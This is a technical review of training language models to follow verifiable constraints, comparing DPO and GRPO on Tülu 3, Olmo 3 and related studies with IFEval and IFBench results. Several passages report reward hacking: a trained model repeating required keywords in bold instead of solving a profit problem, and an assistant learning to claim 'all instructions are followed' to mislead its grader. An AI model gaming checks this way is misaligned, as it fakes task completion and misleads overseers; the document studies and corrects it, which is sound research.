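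Training maximizes the average of $m_{i,t}$, taken first over the tokens of each answer and then over the $G$ answers.

$A_i$ is the answer's advantage, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of token $t$ in that answer divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Clipping limits the size of each step. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token in an answer with a positive advantage brings no further gain once it is 20 percent more probable than before. Many developers also subtract the KL penalty used in RLHF. The checking program affects training only through the rewards $r_i$.

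### One prompt with three constraints

Suppose a user wants a summary of a news article that stays within 100 words, includes a table and never uses the word "crisis". For DPO, a developer stores one summary that meets all three constraints and one that is 150 words long. Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the difference inside the DPO loss is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good summary and halves that of the long one, the difference becomes $\beta \log 4$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.63.

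DPO's loss depends only on how the probability of the good summary changes relative to that of the long one, so the loss can fall while correct summaries become rarer. For example, it falls if the good summary becomes half as probable and the long one an eighth as probable. The pair also doesn't show that length was the problem. If the good summary opens with a headline, training makes headlines more likely too.

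For GRPO, the developer stores only the prompt and the three checks. In the table's example, the model writes four answers. Each answer's reward is the share of constraints it meets, as in *ImpRIF* (2026).

| Answer | Within 100 words | Table | No "crisis" | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 | +1.41 |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | 0.67 | 0 |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | 0.67 | 0 |
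| 4 | no | no | yes | 0.33 | −1.41 |

Training makes the tokens of answer 1 more likely and those of answer 4 less likely. Answers 2 and 3 have no effect yet. As the model improves, the group's average rises, and an answer that misses one constraint then gets a negative advantage.

A developer could instead give a reward of 1 for meeting every constraint and 0 otherwise. Answer 1 would then have an advantage of +1.73 and the other three −0.58 each, although answer 4 is clearly worse than answers 2 and 3. If all four answers missed something, their rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

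Dividing by the standard deviation can also distort the signal. If 15 of 16 answers meet all three constraints and the other misses one, that answer has an advantage of −3.9, the same as if it had missed all three. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) identifies three ways in which GRPO's advantages fail when rewards take only a few values and sometimes hardly vary. Its modified method raised scores on IFEval and FollowBench in tests on models with 2 and 3 billion parameters.

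### The same prompts with DPO and GRPO

Pyatkin and colleagues took requests from Tülu 3's SFT data and added up to five constraints to each. The constraints came from IFEval's 25 types and 29 new types the team wrote for training. To make pairs for DPO, they had five models answer each prompt, then picked one answer that met every constraint and one that broke at least one. This gave 31,751 prompts, each with one pair. They trained two checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B on these prompts, one taken after SFT and the other after Tülu 3's own DPO stage.

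| Starting checkpoint | Test | Before | After DPO on constraints | After GRPO on constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | IFEval | 72.8 | 76.9 | 85.8 |
| SFT | IFBench | 20.7 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| SFT and DPO | IFEval | 81.1 | 79.7 | 89.7 |
| SFT and DPO | IFBench | 25.5 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

GRPO leads DPO on IFEval by 8.9 and 10.0 points, far more than chance would explain when comparing two finished models. Its leads on IFBench, 3.4 and 1.3 points, are below the roughly 5 points needed for a clear difference. Further DPO did not measurably improve the IFEval score of the checkpoint that had already been trained with it. The starting scores come from a separate table and may reflect looser checking, so the small changes under DPO are uncertain.

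Both methods used the same prompts, constraints and checking programs, but they trained on different answers. DPO used one pair of answers per prompt, written by other models. GRPO used groups of answers that the model had just written itself, 16 per prompt in the team's usual setting, so it could correct the mistakes the model was making at that point in training. The experiment therefore compares two complete methods and does not show that the loss formula alone caused the gap.

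The older study by Ivison and colleagues suggests that the source of the reward matters more than the algorithm. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model built on Llama 2, with DPO and with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Meta used for Llama-2-chat. Both methods used the same five preference datasets, and PPO's rewards came from a reward model fitted to those preferences. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across all tests. Its lead was 2.9 points in programming and 1.3 in reasoning, but only 0.1 in instruction following.

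That last figure averages IFEval with two versions of AlpacaEval, and PPO scored 3.4 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2. If the three tests count equally, PPO must have scored about 3 points lower on IFEval. Reinforcement learning alone evidently doesn't improve constraint following when the reward comes from general preferences.

Reward models also seem poor at recognizing answers that meet constraints. Ivison and colleagues had Tülu 2 write 16 answers to each IFEval prompt and let a reward model pick the best. This raised the score from 43.4 to between 46.6 and 51.0, depending on the reward model. A checking program would pick a fully correct answer whenever the 16 included one.

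### Why good pairs are hard to find

Even large models usually failed to meet every constraint in these training prompts. Qwen 72B met them all in 26 percent of cases, Llama 3.1 405B in 21 percent, Tülu 3 70B in 15 percent and Llama 3 8B in 6 percent. The models also tended to succeed on the same easy prompts and fail on the same hard ones, so using more models added fewer pairs than expected. Of the prompts with fully correct answers, 54 percent had a single constraint and only 2 percent had five. A method that needs one perfect answer per prompt therefore trains mostly on prompts with few constraints.

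GRPO can learn from a prompt without a perfect answer, as long as some answers meet more constraints than others. That advantage can't explain the results in the table, because there GRPO used only prompts for which a perfect answer existed. It may partly explain the higher IFBench score of the team's final model, which was trained with GRPO from the same DPO checkpoint on a larger set of prompts. That model scored 92.2 on IFEval and 44.6 on IFBench, the latter 14 points higher than in the controlled experiment, though the amount of training may also have differed.

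A developer could relax the rule and prefer whichever answer meets more constraints. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, point out that this makes the pairs noisy, because the chosen answer may still break some constraints and the rejected one may be better in some ways. For example, a summary that includes a table and avoids the word "crisis" but exceeds 100 words would be preferred to one that meets only the length limit. DPO would then also push the model away from the correct length.

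### How the two answers should differ

The effect of this noise depends on the gap between the two answers. Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, wrote 48,000 prompts with four to six constraints each, using 23 verifiable types that differ from IFEval's. They had Meta's finished Llama 3.1 8B assistant write 64 answers to each prompt and counted the constraints each answer met. They then trained the assistant with DPO on pairs with a chosen difference in that count. The table shows results for prompts with four constraints. The last column shows results on a harder test that puts six of IFEval's constraints in each prompt.

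| Constraints met by the chosen answer | By the rejected answer | IFEval | Six constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 79.2 | 13.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 77.4 | 13.8 |
| 4 | 3 | 74.1 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 0 | 79.0 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 78.7 | 14.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 74.6 | 11.2 |

Models scored about 79 on IFEval when the chosen answer met three more constraints than the rejected one, whether or not the chosen answer was perfect, and about 74 when it met only one more. Developers who can't find perfect answers can therefore use answers that meet three of four constraints, if the rejected answers are much worse. Mixing pairs with large and small gaps had uneven results but sometimes did better than using large gaps alone.

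It also suggests a weakness in the pairs that Pyatkin and colleagues used. They required the rejected answer to break at least one constraint, so many of their pairs may have had a gap of only one constraint. Using the worst available answer as the rejected one might have narrowed GRPO's lead, but probably wouldn't have eliminated it, since the best and worst gaps in Kim and colleagues' table differ by about 5 points.

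Kim and colleagues also tested pairs whose answers begin with the same text. They generated these pairs with a tree search, in which the model writes part of an answer and then continues it in several ways. In the DPO loss, the probabilities of the shared tokens cancel, so training acts only on the text after the answers diverge. Shared beginnings helped most when the two answers met a similar number of constraints. When the preferred answer met four constraints and the rejected answer met three, the IFEval score was 79.6 with a shared beginning and 76.7 without. When the rejected answer met only one, the scores were 79.5 and 79.2. Kim and colleagues conclude that the gain is usually too small to justify the extra computation the search requires.

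Very hard prompts made training worse, even for hard tests. With a gap of three and the same number of pairs, training on prompts with four constraints gave 14.3 percent on the six-constraint test, compared with 12.3 percent for prompts with six constraints.

These experiments show which ways of making preference pairs work better, but they are weaker evidence that such pairs improve a finished assistant. The best versions scored about 80 on IFEval, which is what other teams have reported for Meta's assistant without this training. Kim and colleagues used different test settings, though, averaging over 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.7.

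### Preferences that aren't about constraints

Most preference data come from judges who rate general quality. Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 with DPO on each of 14 such datasets, and its average instruction-following score ranged from 43.4 to 52.8, compared with 44.2 before this training. The choice of data mattered far more than whether they used DPO or PPO. UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs, gave the highest score. GPT-4 had rated the dataset's answers separately on qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Averaging those ratings gave a score of 52.8, slightly better than the 51.1 from using one overall grade.

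The strength of the models that wrote the answers made little difference. Training on 10,000 pairs of answers from strong, middling or weak models gave scores of 47.6, 48.2 and 46.2, respectively. Ivison and colleagues infer that the judgments of which answer is better matter more than the answers themselves.

The criteria judges use can also change the result. In *LearnLM* (2024), a project to adapt Google's Gemini for teaching, raters labelled answers by how well they followed a standing instruction about how to teach. The report found that SFT improved instruction following somewhat and RLHF with these labels improved it much more. It attributes the difference to the subtle distinctions raters made over long conversations, which no simple program could check.

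Training too long on general preferences can make a model worse at following constraints. When Ivison and colleagues extended a PPO run to three passes through the prompts, the AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising, while the IFEval score peaked after half a pass and then declined. A developer who tracked only AlpacaEval 2 would have kept training while the model got worse at following constraints.

### Which constraints to train on

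Pyatkin and colleagues varied the number of constraints in the training prompts for GRPO. Models trained with up to five or six constraints per prompt did better on IFEval and IFBench than models trained with up to three, even though IFEval has at most three per prompt and IFBench at most two. This need not contradict Kim and colleagues' result, because the training sets with up to six constraints also contained prompts with one or two, so the models still had easy cases to learn from. GRPO can also use partly correct answers to prompts with many constraints.

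Training on a wider range of numbers in each constraint also helped. Models trained on ranges that included IFEval's values and went beyond them scored as well on IFEval as models trained on its own ranges, and often better. Training only on numbers outside IFEval's range, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences instead of 1 to 20, lowered scores.

The team also trained on their 29 new constraint types plus between 5 and 25 of IFEval's. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, but the number of IFEval types affected the IFBench score much less. When they instead left out one category of constraint at a time, the IFEval score fell most without length or keywords. It barely changed without capitalization or output formats, perhaps because Tülu 3 had already learned those from its earlier training.

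The final model improved in all four IFBench categories that the team reports:

| IFBench category | Tülu 3 8B after DPO | After GRPO on constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| Format | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| Choice of words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| Sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |

Tülu 3's own RLVR stage, which used only IFEval's constraints, had made almost no difference to performance on unfamiliar ones. The new constraint types therefore probably account for much of the improvement, but not all of it is transfer to unseen constraints. At least one constraint, placing a keyword at a given position in a given sentence, is in both the training list and IFBench. Others are similar, such as a training constraint that requires one palindrome and an IFBench constraint that requires ten. The 19-point rise therefore overstates how much the model improved on new kinds of constraints.

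The form of the training prompts also affects scores. IFBench has a version in which the model must rewrite an earlier answer to meet a constraint. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 45.9 on the ordinary version after training on single requests and 34.7 after training on rewriting. Training on a mix of both gave 54.8, as well as the best score on the rewriting version, 72.9. Leaving one form of request out of training can therefore lower a test score by about 20 points.

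Developers still use this recipe. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that, after DPO, was trained for another 1,400 steps on prompts of this kind. The resulting specialist model followed instructions markedly better. The team measured its IFEval and IFBench scores every 50 steps. If a team uses those scores to decide when to stop training, IFBench is no longer an independent test of its model.

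### Starting from a base model

GRPO can also start from a raw base model, which allows a direct comparison of two ways to train Llama 3.1 8B. One applies Tülu 3's SFT and DPO before training on constraints, and the other trains the base model on constraints directly. Pyatkin and colleagues made the same comparison with Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 2, using the developers' finished assistants as the starting point for the first method.

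| Base model | IFEval, from base | IFEval, from assistant | IFBench, from base | IFBench, from assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.2 | 92.2 | 54.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.8 | 89.1 | 53.7 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 70.4 | 74.5 | 46.6 | 44.6 |

The models trained directly from the base scored slightly lower on IFEval but, for Llama and Qwen, 8 to 10 points higher on IFBench. The team attributes the higher IFBench scores to reasoning, so skipping SFT may not be the cause. The base models used a template that told them to reason before answering, with up to 10,240 tokens for the whole response, while the main experiments with assistants allowed 2,048. A fair comparison of training with and without SFT would let both kinds of model reason.

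The short route also leaves out nearly everything else an assistant needs. The model trained from the Qwen2.5 base won 1.1 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and solved 15.3 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, while the Tülu 3 model won 21.3 percent and solved 83.2 percent. A model can therefore score high on both tests of constraints and still be one that few people would want to use.

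### Answers that pass the checks and ignore the task

Training on constraints also made Tülu 3 worse at general requests. Its AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 33.5 to 21.3 percent as its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2. Its scores on other tests changed little, going from 84.3 to 83.2 on school mathematics, from 68.7 to 66.4 on a knowledge test, and from 68.7 to 68.9 on a set of reasoning tasks.

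In one extreme case, the prompt describes a flower shop that sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each and can sell 25 more for every yuan it takes off the price. The user asks which price cut gives the highest profit. The correct answer is 19.6 yuan, for a daily profit of 10,404 yuan. The prompt also requires at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections, the word "interview" at least five times, and the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The trained model kept repeating those five words in bold instead of working out the price cut. A program that counts words and looks for highlighting would accept this response.

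Some requests make it hard to meet the constraints and still give a good answer. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. Most people would probably prefer a usable recipe with some repetition, but a reward that checks only the constraint gives a higher score to one without repetition, even if it is unusable. Among four finished assistants that the team compared on IFBench, meeting the constraints was most positively associated with high ratings for general quality in Tülu 3 70B and most negatively in Qwen2.5 72B Instruct.

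Pyatkin and colleagues' remedy was to add a general reward model. For an answer with a reward $V$ from the program and a score $S$ from Tülu 3's reward model, the final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is about the reward model's average score. Suppose each of the three constraints on the news summary is worth 1 point. A string of keywords that passes all three checks gets 2.5, because the reward model should score it below 7. A good summary that meets only two constraints gets 3, so training now favors the summary.

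| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT and DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Then GRPO, program's reward only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Then GRPO, mixed reward | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The mixed reward prevented most of the loss on AlpacaEval but also removed more than half of the gain on IFEval. The remaining gain of 4.5 points on IFBench could be chance. Part of the difference may come from training length, since the mixed-reward model trained for 1,100 steps and the team's runs typically took about 2,000. A model trained with the program's reward alone might also have kept more of its general quality if it had been stopped early, so the table can't show how much the reward model contributed.

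Researchers were still studying the problem in late 2026. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) uses Pyatkin and colleagues' set of 95,373 training prompts and the same Tülu 3 checkpoint, along with two Qwen3 models. Its correction, CALIF, uses the probabilities that a reference model assigns to the final answers. Another approach uses a test that a string of keywords can't pass. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) reports results on MathIF, whose main score counts an answer only if it solves a mathematics problem and meets every constraint. The paper's new method, POLPO, had the highest score of the methods compared.

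### Rewards for constraints that no program can check

A program can't check whether a summary is suitable for schoolchildren or keeps a formal tone. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, extended reinforcement learning to such constraints by using rubrics, lists of yes-or-no questions about an answer. For a request about hiking trails in the Ozarks, the rubric includes questions about whether the answer recommends five to eight hikes, orders them from shortest to longest, and replaces two trails from an earlier answer.

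The team built the reward in three steps, each time starting from the assistant Llama 4 Maverick:

1. They fine-tuned one copy on several thousand rubrics by human experts, so that it could write rubrics for new prompts. Its agreement with the experts' rubrics, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.64 to 0.79.
2. They trained another copy to grade answers against a rubric, with SFT on about 5,000 prompts and then reinforcement learning on about 14,000. Experts had graded the same answers, and the reward was the share of questions on which the model matched them. Agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.66 after SFT and to 0.73 after reinforcement learning, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini.
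3. They trained a third copy as the assistant. It received a reward of 1 if the grader answered yes to every question and 0 otherwise.

When the grader is itself a language model, the assistant has something new to exploit. Early in the experiments, the assistant learned to add statements such as "all instructions are followed", which sometimes misled the grader. The team added two questions to every rubric: whether the answer was free of such self-praise, and whether its last sentence was complete. They report that this solved the problem, but support this only with examples, not measurements.

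On the team's own test of 1,645 expert-written prompts, the share of answers that met every criterion rose from 51.4 to 58.1 percent, a gain well outside the margin of error. However, the same company supplied the training and test prompts, so the two sets may resemble each other. On MultiChallenge, another group's test of long conversations, the score rose from 37.4 to 40.3, but with 273 prompts that gain could be due to chance. The IFEval score stayed at 90, which left little room for improvement.

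The Meta team also compared ways of turning the grades into a reward. An all-or-nothing reward gave the best average score, 58.1, while partial credit for the share of criteria met gave 53.6. They suggest that the strict reward matches how the test counts success, and that partial credit lets in more of the grader's errors. But partial credit did better on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, at 64.4 against 56.4, and much worse on single requests. The reported average for a reward halfway between the two is 55.7, but its scores for the three categories average 52.8.

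The choice between rewarding only full success and giving partial credit seems to matter less when a program can check the constraints. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* includes two versions of GRPO. Judging by their names, one rewards full success and the other rewards the share of constraints met. Their scores differed by at most about 1.2 points. Exact checks make partial credit less noisy, which fits the Meta team's explanation.

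### How SFT affects later reinforcement learning

The starting checkpoint also affects the result of reinforcement learning. In the controlled experiment by Pyatkin and colleagues, GRPO reached 85.8 on IFEval from the SFT checkpoint and 89.7 from the DPO checkpoint. The stronger starting model finished ahead in that experiment, but this isn't always the case. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on logic puzzles with a range of SFT losses, then gave each model identical reinforcement learning. The models' ranking after reinforcement learning differed considerably from their ranking after SFT. For Qwen3 1.7B, the loss that gave the best score after SFT gave the worst score after reinforcement learning.

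Zhang and colleagues blame a mismatch between the two stages. SFT teaches the model to continue text that another model wrote, while reinforcement learning works with text that the model writes itself. If the other model often follows a certain opening with steps that this model would almost never take, learning the opening is of little use later. Their method, PEAR, therefore changes how much each token counts in the SFT loss. For token $t$ of an answer with $T$ tokens, one version uses the weight

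$$G_t = \gamma^{\,T-t} \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

where $\pi_\beta$ gives the probabilities of the model that wrote the answer, $y_{<j}$ stands for the tokens before token $j$, and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that keeps the product under control. If the rest of the answer is half as probable for the model in training as for the model that wrote it, and $\gamma$ is 1, the token counts half as much.

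After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen3 1.7B solved 38.3 percent of the logic puzzles on the first attempt when SFT had used PEAR, compared with 13.1 percent after ordinary SFT on the same data. A 1.5B model that had learned from DeepSeek's reasoning answers solved 35 percent of the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition in at least one of eight attempts with PEAR, compared with 5 percent without it. These are the largest gains in the study, and the competition has only 30 problems.

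Most of the evidence concerns logic and mathematics, although Zhang and colleagues report that PEAR also works for instruction following. The mismatch could arise for constraints whenever a stronger model writes the SFT answers, as GPT-4o did for much of Tülu 3. An IFEval score measured right after SFT may then poorly predict which dataset will produce the better assistant after reinforcement learning.

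## Olmo 3, measured after each training stage

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmo 3 with the checkpoints and data from every stage of training, so anyone can trace how one base model becomes two different assistants. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports IFEval and IFBench scores after each stage. Reinforcement learning brought the largest gains, while DPO left IFEval flat or slightly lower, though it raised most other scores. The two finished 32B assistants differ by 28 points on IFBench.

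### Two branches from one base

Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, 7B and 32B. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning (RL), but Instruct splits off from Think after the first round of SFT:

```
Base → Think SFT → Think DPO → Think RL
           ↓
       Instruct SFT → Instruct DPO → Instruct RL
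```

The Instruct models therefore went through two rounds of SFT, Think SFT and then the much smaller Instruct SFT. At 7B, Think SFT used 45.4 billion tokens and Instruct SFT used 3.4 billion. Ettinger and colleagues trained an intermediate Instruct model with and without the first round. It scored 84.7 on IFEval with Think SFT and 81.0 without, and its answers stayed short either way. The gain may come from practice in reasoning or from practice with constraints, since Think SFT includes about 359,000 examples built around constraints.

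The table shows what share of each stage's data is prompts written to test constraints. In Tülu 3's SFT data, the share was 3 percent.

| Stage | Think, prompts | With constraints | Instruct, prompts | With constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2,268,468 | 16% | 2,152,112 | 6% |
| DPO | 200,000 | 11% | 259,922 | 16% |
| RL | 104,869 | 29% | 171,950 | 22% |

For Think SFT, Ai2 had another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, answer the constraint prompts and kept only the answers that a program confirmed met the constraints. The base model had already seen some instructions, because Ai2 added instruction data and reasoning text near the end of pretraining to prepare it for post-training.

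A third branch, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the 7B base. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 of the 7B checkpoints in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* and report IFEval scores of about 49 percent for RL-Zero and 79 percent for the finished Think model. Pyatkin and colleagues got between 70 and 88 percent by training other base models directly on constraints. Prompt wording may partly explain RL-Zero's lower score, since Ettinger and colleagues found that RL-Zero training works much better with simple prompts than with the usual chat markers.

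### Scores after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning

For the 32B Think model, the last column has two scores, one after 750 steps of reinforcement learning and one after 2,300. Ai2 released the model from the longer run as Olmo 3.1 Think.

| Model | Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| Think 7B | IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
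| Instruct 7B | IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.8 |
| Instruct 7B | IFBench | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 |
| Think 32B | IFEval | 83.7 | 82.3 | 89.0, then 93.8 |
| Think 32B | IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6, then 68.1 |
| Instruct 32B | IFEval | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Instruct 32B | IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |

Differences of a point or two in these scores mean little. When Ettinger and colleagues tested 14 models three times each, a model's IFEval score had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, one of the highest among their tests. They also report the 32B Think model's score after DPO as 82.3 in one place and 80.6 in another. By the rule of thumb for comparing two models, a clear difference is a little over 3 points on IFEval at these score levels and about 5 on IFBench.

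By that standard, DPO had no clear effect on IFEval in any of the four models. On IFBench it clearly helped only the 32B Instruct model, by 6.6 points. The 7B Instruct model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 21.8 to 43.3 percent, and its score on a mathematics test rose from 65.1 to 79.6. Gains like these raise the model's average score and hide the lack of clear improvement on IFEval and IFBench. In Tülu 3, DPO raised IFEval by 8 points, but that model started from a lower score, and its preference pairs came from a different procedure.

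Reinforcement learning accounts for all of the Think models' improvement after SFT. At 7B, it added 12 points on IFEval and 13 on IFBench. At 32B, extending training from 750 to 2,300 steps added another 5 points on IFEval and 20 on IFBench, and performance was still rising when the team ran out of computing time. Olmo 3.1 Think scored 68.1 on IFBench, compared with 37.3 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, although the Qwen model did better on programming and knowledge tests.

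Part of that lead probably comes from training on similar constraints. This stage uses the constraint prompts from Pyatkin and colleagues, and some of their training constraints resemble ones in IFBench. Ettinger and colleagues call IFBench an unseen test, but only its prompts are entirely unseen, because the training covered some of the skills it measures.

The Instruct models gained much less from reinforcement learning than the Think models, and they also received less of it. At 7B, Think trained for 1,400 steps and Instruct for 450, with 64 prompts in each step. If the batches reflected the overall mix, Think trained on about 26,000 constraint prompts and Instruct on about 6,000. Think could also generate up to 32,768 tokens per response, four times as many as Instruct.

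Reasoning itself seems to help. Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip their reasoning by starting each response with an empty reasoning section, which lowered the IFEval score by about 8 points. This may overstate the benefit, since the models had never practiced answering that way. Even with reasoning on, the finished Think model scored 79 percent in their test instead of 88. The temperature of 0 they used may explain this, since Ettinger and colleagues report that reasoning models quickly break down at low temperatures.

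Lack of variety in Instruct's answers is unlikely to explain why it gained so much less than Think from reinforcement learning. GRPO needs answers to the same prompt to receive different rewards, which could fail to happen if the answers are too alike. But Think's answers were almost as alike as Instruct's. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much 16 answers to the same IFEval prompt differ in meaning, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The base model scored 0.349, Think after DPO 0.165 and Instruct after DPO 0.154, so both branches had lost about half of their variety before reinforcement learning began.

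### Adding one kind of data at a time

Before choosing the SFT data, the team ran tests on OLMo 2, Ai2's previous model. They started with a base mix of 100,000 examples, then trained new models on the same mix plus up to 100,000 examples of one kind. The table shows some of the results for the Instruct data. The mathematics column is for GSM8K, a set of school problems, and the programming column is for HumanEval+, which has 164 problems.

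| Training data | IFEval | Mathematics | Programming | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mix | 61.7 | 30.1 | 23.2 | 5.8 |
| With instruction-following data | 74.1 | 42.2 | 14.6 | 5.5 |
| With user conversations (WildChat) | 59.7 | 32.2 | 23.2 | 19.2 |
| With programming data | 57.3 | 28.2 | 26.8 | 5.8 |
| With safety data | 56.0 | 28.2 | 14.0 | 6.8 |
| With mathematics data | 54.0 | 39.7 | 18.3 | 5.4 |

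Adding instruction-following data raised the IFEval score by 12.4 points. No other addition raised it, including WildChat, which more than tripled the AlpacaEval win rate. Mathematics data lowered the IFEval score by 7.7 points, well beyond the roughly 4 points that chance could explain at this level.

The loss from adding mathematics data may have a cause other than mathematics interfering with following constraints. The base mix presumably contained some constraint examples, and adding as many as 100,000 mathematics examples would cut their share of the data by up to half. The model may also have picked up the fixed style of worked solutions. To separate these effects, the team would have needed to add the same number of neutral examples. In Tülu 3, removing the mathematics data did not raise the IFEval score, so the effect seems to depend on what else is in the mix.

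The instruction-following data helped with school mathematics at least as much as the mathematics data did, possibly because the model became better at giving its answer in the form the test requires. The instruction-following data also lowered the programming score by almost 9 points, or about 14 problems.

A second set of tests used reasoning data for the Think models, with a base mix of mathematics, science and programming problems. That mix gave an IFEval score of only 35.7, not far above what a network without any pretraining reached in an earlier study, so a model can evidently learn to reason at length about mathematics without learning to follow constraints such as word limits. Adding user conversations to the base mix raised the score to 48.8. Adding constraint prompts written from descriptions of people instead raised it to 70.4, a gain of about 35 points and the largest effect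 of any single kind of data on IFEval in these tests.

Some of these gains may come from training on text that also appears in the test. Karouzos and colleagues searched Olmo 3's post-training data for 13-token sequences that also appear in any of 15 tests. The overlap was at most 2 percent for nine of the tests, but between 7 and 30 percent for IFEval and five others. Ettinger and colleagues had already removed training examples that shared at least half of a test prompt's eight-token sequences. The remaining overlap could be largely standard phrases, because programs add constraints in much the same words each time.

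### When both answers in a pair are good

For the Instruct models' preference data, the team began with the method from Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, in which a GPT model grades several models' answers to each prompt. They updated it by using GPT-4.1 to grade the answers and newer, stronger models to generate them. On average, the new preference pairs were no better than OLMo 2's, and on IFEval they were worse. The table shows how each set of pairs affected the same 7B checkpoint.

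| Preference data | IFEval | AlpacaEval | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 83.2 | 23.8 | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2's pairs | 84.5 | 35.2 | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and writers | 80.8 | 47.5 | 55.4 |
| The same, always including weak writers | 81.9 | 44.4 | 56.3 |
| The same, also rejecting the worst answer | 82.3 | 47.0 | 57.4 |
| Large model against small model | 78.6 | 46.1 | 57.6 |
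| Last two combined | 83.0 | 49.8 | 60.4 |

Ettinger and colleagues think the models newly chosen to write answers were too good. If both summaries of an article stay within 100 words, include the table and avoid the word "crisis", the model being trained can learn only about smaller differences from the pair, such as phrasing. The team therefore made sure two of the four answers came from weaker models, and always used the worst answer as the rejected one. These changes raised the average score by 2 points. IFEval regained only 1.5 of the 3.7 points it had lost, and that gain could be due to chance, so a lack of contrast between answers explains the average score better than the IFEval score.

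The sixth row uses delta learning, which assumes that the gap between two answers matters more than how good either one is. It needs no judge because Qwen3 32B writes every preferred answer and Qwen3 0.6B, which is about fifty times smaller, writes every rejected one. Despite the large contrast between the two, this method gave the lowest IFEval score in the table, clearly below the score before DPO.

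Those two models differ mostly in general quality, and that may be the problem. With reasoning on, they score 87.4 and 62.3 on IFEval. If their failures were independent, only 33 percent of pairs on prompts like IFEval's would have a preferred answer that meets the constraints and a rejected one that breaks them. Both answers would pass in 54 percent of pairs and fail in 5 percent, and in 8 percent only the preferred answer would fail. The models tend to fail on the same hard prompts, so the 8 percent figure is probably too high. But in most pairs both answers would still pass or both would fail, so the choice between them would not teach the model whether to follow its constraints.

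That fits Kim and colleagues' finding that preference pairs help most when one answer meets several more constraints than the other. It also fits another Ai2 experiment, in which the team varied the subjects of the prompts in the preference data. IFEval scores fell in all eleven versions, from 82.1 to between 74.1 and 79.3. The score was 75.2 without the instruction-following prompts, about the same as without the programming prompts (75.8) or the safety prompts (74.7). If the instruction-following pairs had taught much about constraints, removing them should have lowered the score more than removing the others.

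In a fifth of the pairs graded by GPT-4.1, the preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. A model that learns from such pairs to write longer answers will have more trouble keeping to a 100-word limit. The team limited the difference to 100 tokens in pairs from ordinary chat. This shortened the model's answers and lowered its mathematics scores, but led to better results after reinforcement learning. The team doesn't report how it affected IFEval scores.

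### Imitating the better answer or learning from the pair

The Olmo 3 team also used delta learning to compare SFT and DPO directly. They started from a 7B Think checkpoint that had already been through SFT. They trained one copy with further SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers and another with DPO, using the same answers as the preferred answer in each pair.

| 7B Think checkpoint | IFEval | 2025 AIME (mathematics) | Average of ten tests |
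|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 79.7 | 58.8 | 70.3 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | 76.0 | 52.8 | 64.5 |
| DPO on the pairs | 75.2 | 66.3 | 72.9 |

Imitating Qwen3 32B's answers lowered the checkpoint's score on all ten tests, although Qwen3 32B outscores the checkpoint on every one. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that these answers were weaker than those the model had already learned from. DPO training, which contrasted the same answers with much worse ones, was useful, but its advantage over imitation was in mathematics, programming and reasoning. On IFEval, both methods lowered the score, and the difference between them was too small to matter.

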